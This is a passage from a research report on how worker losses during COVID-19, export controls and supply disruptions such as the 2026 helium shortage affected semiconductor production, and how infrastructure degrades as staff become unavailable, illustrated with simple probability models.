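Resets and spare parts can keep a data centre's servers running for a while, but eventually it needs new chips. COVID-19 kept many chip workers at home, and it coincided with a worldwide chip shortage that began in late 2020 and eased during 2023. The shortage halted car production lines around the world, and *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars in lost GDP. Staff absences probably caused only a small part of the shortage. They did the most harm in the summer of 2021, at plants that package and test chips rather than at fabs.

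### Where the shortage came from

Chip makers shipped more chips in 2021 than in any earlier year, but demand grew faster. When lockdowns cut car sales in spring 2020, carmakers cancelled their chip orders. Meanwhile, people working from home were buying laptops, tablets and games consoles, so chip makers gave the spare capacity to electronics companies, which bought chips that were more profitable to make. When car sales recovered later in 2020 and carmakers wanted chips again, the factories had no spare capacity.

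Carmakers had little bargaining power. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, earned only 4 per cent of its 2020 revenue from car chips and nearly half from smartphone chips, according to *Understanding Systemic Disruption from the Covid-19-induced Semiconductor Shortage for the Auto Industry* (Ramani, Ghosh and Sodhi, 2022). Huawei and other Chinese companies had also been stockpiling chips because they feared American sanctions, and nervous buyers placed the same order twice.

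Several accidents then reduced supply. In February 2021 a winter storm and power failure in Texas stopped fabs run by Samsung, NXP and Infineon. The power was off for days, but a sudden stop ruins partly made wafers, and the machines need weeks of checks before they can run normally. NXP estimated that it had lost about a month's wafer production and $100 million in revenue. Samsung estimated its loss at 300 to 400 billion won (roughly $270 million to $360 million). In March a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan damaged nearly two-thirds of the area that made car chips. Data Center Dynamics also lists a drought and power cuts in Taiwan, although the drought seems to have reduced output only slightly because fabs brought in water by lorry.

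Nobody seems to have published what percentage of the chip shortage each cause accounted for. The best official evidence is the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), based on responses from more than 150 companies, including nearly all the big chip producers. Buyers' median demand for the chips they named was as much as 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019. The main bottleneck was fab capacity. Fabs ran at over 90 per cent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 to the end of 2021, so they are very unlikely to have been badly short of staff. But the companies also complained of COVID-related shutdowns, and some identified packaging and testing as a bottleneck.

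There is less academic evidence on how much staff shortages contributed to the chip shortage. Ramani and colleagues sorted 209 news articles about the car industry's chip shortage by the causes they mentioned. The category covering labour shortages, strikes and property problems drew on only 10 articles, compared with 46 for chip makers' decisions to give capacity to other customers. Another 12 articles covered the reverse problem, car workers sent home because there were no chips. These counts measure journalists' attention rather than lost chip production, and the articles end in June 2021, just before the worst plant closures in Malaysia.

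Rising demand and limited fab capacity were probably the main causes of the chip shortage. Carmakers suffered more than phone makers largely because they had cancelled orders. Fires, storms and staff shortages made the shortage worse because fabs were already running near full capacity and couldn't make up the lost output.

### Malaysia in the summer of 2021

Malaysia handles about 13 per cent of the world's chip packaging and testing. As the country prepared for a lockdown in June 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), which represents American chip companies, asked the Malaysian trade minister to exempt chip plants, as he had in earlier lockdowns. The government let electronics companies bring in 60 per cent of their workers, while carmakers and steelmakers could bring in only 10 per cent (The Edge Malaysia, 2021).

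Infections could still close a plant. *This Southeast Asian country's COVID surge may worsen the car chip shortage* (Wu, Lee and Ngui, 2021) describes unofficial guidelines under which a factory with more than three infected workers had to shut for up to two weeks for cleaning. That limit was very low for a site with several thousand employees.

The worst known case was at the STMicroelectronics plant in Muar, which had about 4,200 workers. Health officials confirmed an outbreak there on 9 July 2021. The company says it closed the plant for 11 days that month. After it reopened, the trade ministry ordered a full shutdown from 29 July to 4 August. On 17 August, *ST Microelectronics Malaysia* (2021), by the trade union federation IndustriALL, reported 19 deaths, more than 100 workers still infected and about 600 in quarantine. If the infected and quarantined groups didn't overlap, about one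 worker in six was absent. It also says that only parts of the plant had closed before 29 July, which doesn't quite match the company's account.

At least 20 Muar workers, or one in 210, eventually died. The Taipei Times (2021) compares this with one in 1,100 for Malaysia as a whole. The plant stayed partly open during the outbreak, and some employees worked 12-hour shifts to meet demand. One worker said the plant took temperatures at the entrance but didn't test people for the virus.

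STMicroelectronics' *Q3 2021 Financial Results* (2021) reported that disruption at the Muar plant reduced that quarter's revenue by about $100 million more than the company had first allowed for, mostly in car chips, but didn't give the total loss. The extra loss alone was about as much as the Texas storm cost NXP. STMicroelectronics' overall revenue still rose by 6.9 per cent from the previous quarter.

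Other companies in Malaysia lost less. Infineon put the cost of its closures in the "high double-digit" millions of euros. Unisem, a Malaysian packaging company, shut some plants in September after three of its 3,500 employees died. The Edge Singapore reports that Unisem expected to lose about 2 per cent of its annual production, or roughly one week's output.

### King Yuan's missing floor staff

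King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese company that tests and packages chips for customers including Intel and Samsung, provides the clearest figures. In early June 2021 it stopped its factories in Miaoli County for 48 hours to disinfect them. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Chip Packaging Hub Halts Production After COVID-19 Outbreak* reports that the stoppage was expected to reduce the month's output by 4 to 6 per cent.

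The government then ordered all the company's migrant workers to stop work for 14 days. By 6 June, according to Taiwan News, screening had found 195 infections among 7,106 employees, or 2.7 per cent. The order kept about 2,100 people, or 30 per cent of employees, off work. So even if every infected employee was a migrant worker, the order kept nearly ten people who had not tested positive off work for each one who had.

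King Yuan kept production running by moving local employees onto the factory floor, but the Taipei Times (2021) reported that the company now expected June output to fall by 30 to 35 per cent. That is more than the lost working time would suggest. Losing 30 per cent of workers for 14 days of a 30-day month removes 14 per cent of the month's labour, and the two-day stop removes at most another 7 per cent, for a total of at most 21 per cent.

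The likely reason is that many of the absent workers operated the machines. Ellis and Wang (2021) say most infections were among foreign workers, including factory-floor staff. An accountant or an engineer can stand in for a machine operator, but would probably work more slowly at first. The 30 to 35 per cent figure is a company forecast from the first week, so it may have been too pessimistic.

### How a two-dollar chip stopped car factories

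These losses were tiny compared with world chip sales, which were about $550 billion in 2021. The STMicroelectronics figure, Infineon's upper limit, a third of King Yuan's monthly revenue and 2 per cent of Unisem's annual revenue add up to roughly $250 million, or about 0.05 per cent of those sales. This sum leaves out other companies and the first part of the Muar loss, and it counts King Yuan's testing fees rather than the far more valuable chips it couldn't test. But a loss ten times as large would still be only about half a per cent of sales.

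Carmakers noticed it anyway, because a car with one chip missing can't leave the factory. STMicroelectronics' Muar plant supplied Bosch with chips for electronic stability systems, which brake individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Chinese carmakers estimated that Bosch supplied about 70 per cent of the stability-system chips in their industry (Tang, 2021, *Bosch ESP Chip Price Soars Over 300 Times on China Black Market*). Bosch's two main competitors, Continental and Mando, also depended on STMicroelectronics.

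On 17 August a Bosch executive in China said that the company's supplier in Muar had shut the day before, and that several kinds of chip would be unavailable for some time. Earlier closures had already raised black-market prices. A stability chip that normally cost 13 yuan ($2) was selling for about 1,500 yuan at the start of August and about 4,000 yuan by mid-September.

In *Semiconductor shortage to run into 2022* (Cao, 2021), Bosch China's president, Chen Yudong, says the company could meet only 20 per cent of its customers' orders in July and August 2021. In October it could meet half, and Chen didn't expect the share to return to its early-2021 level until 2022. In SemiMedia's *Bosch China* (2021), he says that carmakers who missed their September production targets did so "mostly because of us". Chinese car production that month was 17.9 per cent lower than a year earlier. The disruption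 at Muar accounted for only part of the fall, since Bosch also bought chips from Infineon's Malaysian plants and carmakers were short of other parts.

A few weeks of closures at Muar contributed to a shortage in China that lasted for months. Chips take weeks to pass from the testing plant to Bosch and then to the carmaker. STMicroelectronics also had no spare capacity to make up the loss, because demand for its car chips was well above what it could produce.

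American car factories also ran short of chips. Nissan shut its 6,700-worker plant in Smyrna, Tennessee, for two weeks from 16 August. CBS News' *Tennessee Nissan plant to close for 2 weeks due to chip shortage* attributes the closure to an outbreak at an unnamed chip factory in Malaysia. The Smyrna plant made 532,000 vehicles in 2019, according to Automotive Logistics (2021), so two weeks' production at that rate would have been about 20,000.

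The Department of Commerce found that buyers' median stock of the chips they had most trouble getting fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. With 40 days' supply, a carmaker could have kept producing through a two-week closure in Malaysia.

### Why the fabs kept running

Limits on the number of workers hurt packaging plants more than fabs because fabs need far fewer people for each task. Automated systems carry wafers between machines in a fab, while packaging and testing still involved a lot of manual work in 2021. Wu and colleagues attribute this explanation to two analysts at IHS, a market research company.

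Shared housing increased the risk at King Yuan. Wang (2021) reported in *King Yuan to test all staff after workers confirmed positive* that the first infections appeared in migrant workers' dormitories. When two workers tested positive, the authorities quarantined 240 others. People who share both rooms and production lines can infect each other in either place, and one case can put a whole building into quarantine.

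Location may also explain some of the difference between fabs and packaging plants. Many of the most important fabs were in Taiwan and South Korea, which had fairly few infections in 2020 and early 2021, while much of the packaging was in Malaysia, where infections rose sharply.

The Chinese city of Xi'an allows a slightly better comparison, because it had both a packaging and testing plant and a fab under the same lockdown, which began on 23 December 2021. Micron, which packaged and tested memory chips there, said in *Micron Statement on Current Situation on Covid in Xi'an, China*, published by StorageNewsletter, that the lockdown had reduced its workforce and some of its output. Samsung had a fab in the city that made flash memory, the type used for storage. 思坦 reports in *Chinese city Xi'an's pandemic lockdown raises concern for DRAM and NAND memory* that Samsung started fewer wafers.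 But the research company TrendForce, in an analysis republished by TechPowerUp, found no noticeable effect on the city's fabs.

Neither company seems to have published figures for staff absences, infections or lost production. Caixin Global (2022) reported staff shortages at both and noted that together they supplied 67 per cent of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers. That was their worldwide share, not the share made in Xi'an, so it overstates how much of the supply was at risk.

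Shanghai's chip factories kept running during the lockdown of spring 2022 by having workers live on site. This arrangement, which officials called a closed loop, sequestered workers on a much larger scale than the grid operators had. Shanghai GTA Semiconductor housed almost 1,000 workers at one plant from 15 March and told Yicai Global that the plant was running at full capacity (*Shanghai's Chipmakers Reach 90% Capacity Amid Lockdown*). The company needed a special pass from the city to bring in materials and supplies for the workers.

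At SMIC, China's largest chip maker, more than 60 per cent of the Shanghai workforce lived on site, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC has two-thirds of Shanghai workers sleeping*. SMIC warned that it might lose 5 per cent of its production in the second quarter. It later reported that it had lost less than expected and was using 97.1 per cent of its capacity, though that figure covers the whole company, including fabs in other cities.

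This was partly because some SMIC fabs skipped their annual maintenance that quarter due to movement restrictions. Power companies had similarly put off overhauls.

### Sick workers and closure orders

In the cases with figures, government orders kept more workers away than infection did. At King Yuan, about 2,100 people were off work when 195 had tested positive. At Muar, 600 were in quarantine when just over 100 were infected. Citywide lockdowns in Xi'an and Shanghai also stopped workers who had no known contact with an infected person from getting to their factories.

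| Plant | Known infections or deaths | Workers kept away | Reported loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics, Muar | 19 dead and over 100 infected by 17 August 2021 | About 600 in quarantine, everyone during full closures | About $100 million more than first expected | IndustriALL, STMicroelectronics |
| King Yuan, Taiwan | 195 infected | About 2,100 for 14 days | 30 to 35 per cent of June output (forecast) | Taiwan News, Taipei Times |
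| Micron, Xi'an | Not published | Not published | "Some impact" on output | StorageNewsletter |
| SMIC, Shanghai | Not published | Up to 40 per cent not living on site | Up to 5 per cent of the quarter's output (forecast) | South China Morning Post, SMIC |

Without the government orders, which were meant to stop infections, more workers would have fallen ill, so the factories might not have produced more. The Muar plant stayed partly open in July, and its death rate was about five times the national average, while Unisem's was close to the average. The danger to workers was real, but two plants are too few to show that staying open caused the difference, and a factory workforce isn't a typical sample of a country's population.

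Officials could also lift these orders, as Australian officials relaxed isolation rules for energy workers. King Yuan's migrant workers were due back after two weeks. Malaysia let companies bring back their full workforce once more than 80 per cent of it was fully vaccinated. STMicroelectronics returned its Muar plant to full capacity before the end of September.

In a much deadlier pandemic, many healthy workers would stay at home out of fear, as in NISAC's Fear-40 simulation, even if governments did not order them to. It would also be harder to persuade them to come back. Exemptions would help less, because a permit to operate with 60 per cent of the workforce is useful only if that many are willing and able to come in.

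### Twenty deaths among 4,200 workers

The worst-hit plant in these reports permanently lost about half a per cent of its staff. These deaths were terrible for the families, but the plant could carry on without those workers once the rest returned. No chip factory in this period is known to have permanently lost even a tenth of its workforce so, as with the grids, the record can't show the effects of heavy permanent losses.

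The 2020–2023 shortages also provide little evidence about the loss of specialists. King Yuan could move local staff onto the floor because they were still available. A disease that killed people in every job would leave fewer people to fill in, and no one could replace a fab's engineers at short notice. Suppliers outside Shanghai kept delivering materials to the city's fabs throughout the lockdown, but in a pandemic with mass deaths they might lose workers too.

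COVID-19 showed how quickly a local loss can affect customers when stocks are low. Many of the scarcest products in 2021 were simple, older types of chip, including some that control electrical power. GPU servers, like cars, need chips of this kind. A company with plenty of finished GPUs might still be unable to build servers if one packaging plant stopped supplying a two-dollar part.

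## How long could chip factories produce without their workers?

Without its workers, a modern chip factory would probably stop finishing wafers within a few days. This is an engineering estimate, because nobody has tested a working factory without staff. The factories that kept running through COVID-19 lockdowns still had engineers inside, some of whom slept there.

### A wafer's three months

An advanced chip takes about three months and often more than a thousand steps to make. One machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects part of the circuit's pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the layer beneath, add new material, clean the wafer and measure the result. The wafer then repeats the cycle for the next layer, up to hundreds of times for an advanced chip, according to Fuller, writing about American export controls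 on this equipment.

Wafers spend much of that time queueing, so a big chip maker always has many unfinished ones. TSMC's annual report for 2025 gives its four largest sites a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers, presumably per year. If those sites ran at full capacity and every wafer took three months, about 3.25 million wafers (13 million × 3/12) would be in progress at once. The real number is lower, since older designs take less time.

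Few of those wafers would become chips if the staff vanished. If the machines ran for three more days, for example, only the wafers within three days of the end of the process would be finished, or about one in 30.

### What the machines do alone

Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software decides where each box goes next. TSMC reports that it has extended this transport system to connect separate fab areas. It is now extending the system to its packaging plants and has designed a new wafer carrier for them. The company also reports that it has built AI into its scheduling software, and it uses machine learning to detect equipment faults, inspect wafers for defects and estimate some measurements without taking them. TSMC also mentions mobile robots on its website.

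No large chip maker seems to have published how long one of its factories can run without human help. Engineers call a factory that can run with nobody inside "lights-out", but TSMC's documents don't describe its factories that way. Its annual report presents automation as a way to make employees more productive, and describes wearable devices that let engineers in different places work together. TSMC is still developing a system to speed up the recovery of its wafer transport after earthquakes.

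Technicians still clean the machines' chambers, replace worn parts and restart machines that have stopped. Process engineers work out why a measurement is drifting and what to change. The software that detects drift typically holds the wafers or stops the machine, because carrying on could ruin all the wafers that follow. In an empty fab, good fault detection would stop production sooner, though it would save some wafers from damage.

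### What would stop production first

Machine faults are the likeliest cause. Suppose a fab has 50 kinds of essential machine, with three of each, and that a machine runs for a week on average before it needs a person. After *t* days, the chance that all the machines of at least one kind have stopped is

1 − [1 − (1 − e^(−t/7))³]⁵⁰

This reaches 50 per cent after 1.9 days, or after 7.4 days with ten machines of each kind. The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that faults are independent. Losing one kind of machine doesn't stop the whole fab at once, because wafers at other stages can keep moving until they need it. But every new wafer must go through the same sequence, so the queue at the missing step would soon hold up nearly everything.

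The table gives rough estimates for the other weak points. Each assumes that everything else keeps working.

| What the fab would lack | When production would suffer |
|---|---|
| People to clear faults and release held wafers | Hours to a few days |
| Grid power, if the grid had no staff either | A day or two |
| Nitrogen and other gases from a neighbouring plant | At that plant's first serious fault, or within weeks |
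| Photoresist and other chemicals | Days to weeks |
| Ultrapure water for rinsing wafers | Days to weeks |
| Routine maintenance | One to several weeks |
| Helium | Weeks to months |

A fab makes ultrapure water by passing the town's supply through filters, membranes and resins that remove almost all impurities. The equipment is largely automatic, but it needs fresh chemicals and filters, and the waterworks has to keep pumping.

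A fab's gas supply can depend on very few people. TSMC's first Arizona fab gets its gases from a nearby plant run by Linde, an industrial gas company. Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped* cites 2020 planning documents that said the plant would employ 14 people on site and 14 lorry drivers. The deaths of about 28 people at another company could therefore stop a fab with thousands of staff.

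A power failure at the Linde plant in September 2025 showed how quickly this can happen. Culpium's unnamed sources say that the fab stopped for at least a few hours and scrapped thousands of wafers. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) adds that impure gas had reached the fab. TSMC confirmed the supplier's power cut but not the loss of wafers (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*). The Arizona unit's quarterly profit fell from about $140 million to $1.4 million, but TSMC attributes this to the cost of starting to build another fab, so the outage may explain little of the fall.

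### Why a short power cut ruins wafers

If power fails while a machine is etching a layer, the layer is left partly etched, to an uncertain depth. Many steps also have to follow the previous one within a set time. For example, a freshly cleaned surface starts to react with the air, so the next machine has to cover it within hours. If the fans stop, dust settles on the machines and any exposed wafers.

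Even a very short voltage dip can disrupt production. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab in Japan dropped for 0.07 seconds, and the company warned that shipments could fall by up to a fifth over the next two months. In 2021 construction workers cut a power line to a TSMC site in Taiwan. Backup generators limited the damage and full power returned the same evening, but Tom's Hardware's *Power Outage Prompts TSMC to Halt Production of Mature Process Nodes* cites an estimate that the cut affected up to 40,000 wafers. Backup equipment sometimes prevents any loss. Wccftech's *TSMC’s Leading-Edge Chip Plant Suffers 90% Voltage Drop* reports that TSMC kept the plant running throughout the drop.

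Restarting a fab takes far longer than the power cut that stopped it. A 13-minute cut at the same Japanese memory site in June 2019 disrupted production for about a month, even with a full staff working on the recovery. The Texas fabs that lost power in 2021 also needed weeks of checks.

A fab that had stood cold for months would be in much worse condition. Bacteria grow in still water pipes, vacuum pumps can seize, and the quartz tubes inside furnaces can crack as they cool. Staff would have to clean the building, purge the gas and chemical lines, and run test wafers through every machine. Then they would wait about three months for the first complete wafers. They could test parts of the process sooner, but some mistakes made in the first week would show up only in the final electrical tests.

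### Losing the outside engineers

Fabs also depend on people they don't employ. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It has thousands of customer-support engineers, many based at customers' fabs, where they install and maintain the machines and replace parts. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA provide similar support for other equipment.

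In October 2022 many of these engineers left Chinese fabs within days of the US government introducing new export rules. Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China* (2022) calls the rules, introduced on 7 October, an effective embargo on equipment and technology for making certain advanced chips. They also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make such chips. By 12 October, KLA and Lam had begun withdrawing staff stationed at YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory. The two companies stopped supporting machines already installed there and suspended installing new ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China*. ASML was still working out which fabs the rules covered, according to a memo to its American managers that the South China Morning Post obtained.

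The chip makers also lost some of their own employees. IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector* describes reported resignations by American employees, including senior managers, at YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and two other companies. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of everyone who left.

YMTC kept producing. It had reportedly bought all the equipment and spare parts it could in the weeks before the controls took effect, and Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* judged its short-term output secure. Installing new machines and replacing faulty parts was the harder problem, because nobody outside the company knew whether its own engineers could do it. Over the following years YMTC turned increasingly to Chinese equipment makers, and it later sold more advanced memory chips than it had before the controls. China's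 total chip output rose in 2023 and by about a fifth in 2024.

These figures don't measure the effect of the withdrawal alone. Most Chinese chips are older types that the rules didn't cover, and demand for memory was already falling in late 2022. Some suppliers could also keep serving Chinese fabs with non-American staff. But the outcome suggests that a fab with its own engineers and a good stock of parts can do without many outside specialists for months, and perhaps much longer. Expansion suffers sooner because new machines have to be installed before use.

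A pandemic would be harder on a chip factory than what YMTC went through. YMTC kept nearly all its own workers and could hire more, and Chinese suppliers were free to develop substitutes. If half of YMTC's engineers and half of its suppliers' engineers had also died, the survivors would have had far less time for unfamiliar repairs.

### What Arizona needed from Taiwan

TSMC's plant in Arizona is better evidence about tacit knowledge, because the company tried to reproduce a working fab in a place where few people knew how to run one. It had money, complete designs and living experts, but in July 2023 it had to postpone production from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to build and equip a fab, and Fortune (2023) reported that TSMC was seeking visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers.

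The plant still depended on staff from Taiwan after construction. More than half of its 3,000 employees in May 2025 were American hires, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). The rest were Taiwanese, most of them there temporarily to train new colleagues.

In October 2024, the Arizona plant's early yield (the share of its chips that worked) was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan (Fortune, 2024). Patel and colleagues caution that the Taiwanese plants had already spent more than two years perfecting the same process. Most of the early Arizona chips were also small, at roughly 100 square millimetres, while a plant in Taiwan was making Nvidia GPUs of nearly 800 square millimetres.

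Chip size matters because one defect can ruin a whole chip. In the simplest model, yield is

Y = e^(−A·D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an invented figure, 90 per cent of the small chips would work but only 45 per cent of the large ones. A difference of 4 points could easily come from the mix of products. So the Arizona figures show that TSMC can transfer a mature process successfully, but they don't show that the new staff had become better at it than the Taiwanese.

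By July 2026 TSMC's first Arizona fab was contributing to profits, and the second was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of the year (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives a target of late 2027 for volume production at the second fab. TSMC had a rougher start with WaferTech, a fab it founded in Washington state in 1996. Patel and colleagues write that it took four years to get operations there running normally.

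In both cases, the people who knew the process could fly in. Of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees, 87 per cent work in Taiwan, and Patel and colleagues note that the company has a limited number of engineers available to start up fabs abroad. A disease that killed most of those engineers would leave few people to run the fabs or train replacements.

### Could other people restart the fabs?

In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it's quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. This is conjecture, and neither he nor Cotra supports it with a calculation. Patel and colleagues also write that restoring advanced chipmaking "from zero" would take decades, but they don't explain their estimate, and starting from zero means replacing the factories too.

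TSMC's experience abroad suggests that newcomers would probably need years to learn to make the most advanced chips. Without teachers, they would have to learn from failed wafers, and might not discover a mistake for up to three months. They might also damage machines that nobody was left to repair.

It might not take decades. Much of the industry's knowledge is written down. TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets with the company between 2013 and 2025, about 50,000 a year, though we can't tell from that number how useful the entries are or whether a stranger could follow them. Newcomers could also begin with older, simpler chips, which need fewer steps and less exacting equipment.

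Cotra replies to Lee that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this specialised work before any disaster. Such training would reduce the amount of undocumented knowledge. Cotra also argues that very capable AI systems might learn the work quickly from textbooks and experiments. This might reduce the number of failed experiments, though a wafer would still take weeks or months to go through the fab.

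Lee's case is also more extreme than almost any pandemic. If a tenth of the engineers survived, they could pool their knowledge at a few fabs and teach others. How much they could restart would depend heavily on which engineers survived.

### Bottlenecks further up the chain

Even a fully staffed fab would stop without supplies, and the whole industry gets some of those supplies from a handful of places. ASML's most advanced machines use mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. Two mining companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the high-purity quartz for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. A hurricane stopped both in September 2024, but they resumed production within weeks, before any widespread chip shortage appeared.

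Two Ukrainian companies supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon, which some lithography lasers need, until Russia's invasion stopped their production in 2022. Chip makers used their stocks, bought neon elsewhere and recycled more of it, and no major fab is known to have closed for lack of it.

TSMC spreads its risk across several suppliers, listing five each for wafers, chemicals, gases and lithographic materials, but three unnamed companies accounted for 55 per cent of its purchases in 2025. It says most of its chemical suppliers have built their newer plants near its own. This makes deliveries easier, but a severe local outbreak could hit a fab and its suppliers in the same week.

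Helium became the main test in 2026. Fabs use it to carry heat away from wafers, among other things, and most of its uses there have no affordable substitute. On 28 February Iranian strikes shut Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, removing about 30 per cent of the world's supply (Tom's Hardware, *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*). The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked exports. Taiwan was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

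Other governments then restricted helium exports to protect their own supplies. Russia did so in April, and China followed on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). By then the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

The fabs seem to have coped. In July, TSMC's finance chief called the effect of the conflict manageable, citing varied suppliers and safety stocks, in an interview reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026). Eight months into the disruption, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. The shortage was still serious enough for the US government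 to add helium to its list of critical materials in October. St. John (2026) notes in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that the government could no longer draw on a national reserve, because it had finished selling its helium system in 2024.

In all of these disruptions, healthy people found new suppliers, rerouted ships and repaired mines. Stocks alone would not have lasted as long. IDTechEx, a consultancy, reports that helium leaks from storage containers at about 1 per cent a day. At that rate, a fab that used no helium would still lose 26 per cent of its stock in 30 days and 60 per cent in 90.

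### New chips and chips already in use

If the fabs stopped, GPUs already in use could keep running. Data centres would also receive new ones for a while, if people were still there to finish and install them, because many chips would already be in packaging plants, warehouses or half-built servers. After that, they would stop growing, and later they would have no replacements for GPUs that broke.

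If chip deliveries stopped, data centres would at first miss out on far more new GPUs than they lost to faults. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs and had expected to have 200,000 within a year. At the fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 training job, about 9 per cent a year, it would have roughly 91,000 working GPUs a year after deliveries stopped. This assumes that technicians keep the servers, cooling and power equipment in repair.

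## Does infrastructure fail gradually or suddenly as workers are lost?

Even a very deadly pandemic would probably leave some trained workers alive, so most grids, data centres and fabs would have too few workers rather than none. A single plant tends to stop abruptly when it runs short of qualified staff. A system of many plants that can stand in for one another usually gets worse gradually, but it can also collapse suddenly if a failure in one part spreads. Venezuela's grid lost skilled workers for years, and it both deteriorated gradually and collapsed suddenly.

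### When one more absence stops a plant

Minimum staffing is the simplest reason for a sudden stop. A control room that needs four people can run normally with four but not safely with three. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (Bienstock and Zenteno, 2012) cites planning estimates that a refinery would have to shut down after losing 30 per cent of its staff, and that about 90 per cent of the staff at a water-treatment plant are critical. NISAC's cut-offs of 35 and 50 per cent for power stations are also planning estimates.

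Losing a few rare specialists can also stop a plant that still has plenty of operators. Mutual assistance may not supply replacements in a severe epidemic because, as Bienstock and Zenteno point out, other organisations may want the same staff.

An invented example shows how steep the drop can be. Suppose a plant has 20 qualified operators and needs any 10 of them. If each is available with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance that the plant can run is

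P = Σ C(20, k) · aᵏ · (1 − a)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* operators out of 20. The table also shows what happens to a group of ten such plants.

| Chance that each operator is available | One plant can run | All ten plants can run | Average number of plants running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 98% | 84% | 9.8 |
| 0.6 | 87% | 26% | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.5% | 5.9 |
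| 0.3 | 5% | Almost zero | 0.5 |

If the ten plants are links in one supply chain, all of them must run, and the chain fails suddenly, going from fairly reliable to almost certain to fail as staff availability falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If ten identical plants with identical crews are instead power stations on one grid, customers can use whatever is running, so supply declines gradually and the same loss of staff cuts it by about 40 per cent.

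Operators at one plant can infect each other, so their absences may not be independent, and this greatly affects the result. Suppose that 90 per cent of operators are available in half of all weeks, and an outbreak cuts this to 50 per cent in the other half. Average availability is still 70 per cent, but the chance that a given plant can run in a given week falls from 98 per cent, if absences were independent, to 79 per cent. If outbreaks occur independently at each plant, the chance that all ten plants can run is only 10 per cent. If outbreaks hit every plant in the same weeks, it is 50 per cent, because the plants also have their outbreak-free weeks at the same time.

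At lower availability, shared outbreaks can increase the time that all ten plants run. If availability alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 at all the plants together, they can all run 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent if every operator has an independent 50 per cent chance of being available. Correlated illness therefore makes the threshold in the table less sharp.

Sharing staff has the opposite effect. If any of the 200 operators could work at any of the ten plants, the group would need 100 operators. It would have enough operators 93 per cent of the time at an availability of 0.55, but only 9 per cent of the time at 0.45. Sharing keeps the plants running through losses that would have stopped separately staffed plants, but the group then fails over a very narrow range of availability. Real operators are less interchangeable than this, particularly at nuclear plants. If the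 ten plants all depend on one small outside repair team, losing that team could stop all of them.

These probabilities describe absenteeism. If the missing operators have died, a plant stays closed until it can train or borrow others.

### Outages that cause more absence

ALLFED, a research group that plans for global disasters, describes a spiral in which people lose water or electricity, infections rise, more essential workers are absent, and more utilities fail. Its interviews with people in essential industries suggest that this could start with one infection in a power-station control room, which can send the whole shift into quarantine. Without planning, a company could reportedly run out of operators within weeks.

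A simple equation shows when such a spiral would get out of control. Let *a₀* be the percentage of workers absent because of the disease alone, and suppose that each percentage point of absence leads, through outages, to another *r* points. Total absence *a* is then

a = a₀ + r·a, so a = a₀ / (1 − r)

If 20 per cent of workers are absent at first, an *r* of 0.2 raises the total to 25 per cent and an *r* of 0.5 raises it to 40 per cent. At 0.8 or above, everyone ends up absent. In practice, *r* would be close to zero while plants had staff to spare and might rise quickly once they began to fall below minimum staffing.

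Nobody seems to have measured *r*. The nearest evidence concerns American households at risk of disconnection, mostly over unpaid bills. ALLFED cites research suggesting that a national ban on utility disconnections could have reduced COVID-19 infections by up to 9 per cent and deaths by up to 15 per cent. This supports the idea that losing utilities leads to illness, but it does not show how many of those infected worked at a utility.

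### What the theories predict

Three bodies of theory on how failures spread lead to different conclusions about how suddenly infrastructure would fail, largely because they rest on different assumptions.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks of linked points, such as power stations and the computers that control them, in which every point needs a partner in the other network. Removing some points at random stops their partners, which cuts other points off from the main connected cluster. Those points and their partners then stop too, and the cascade continues until no more points are cut off.

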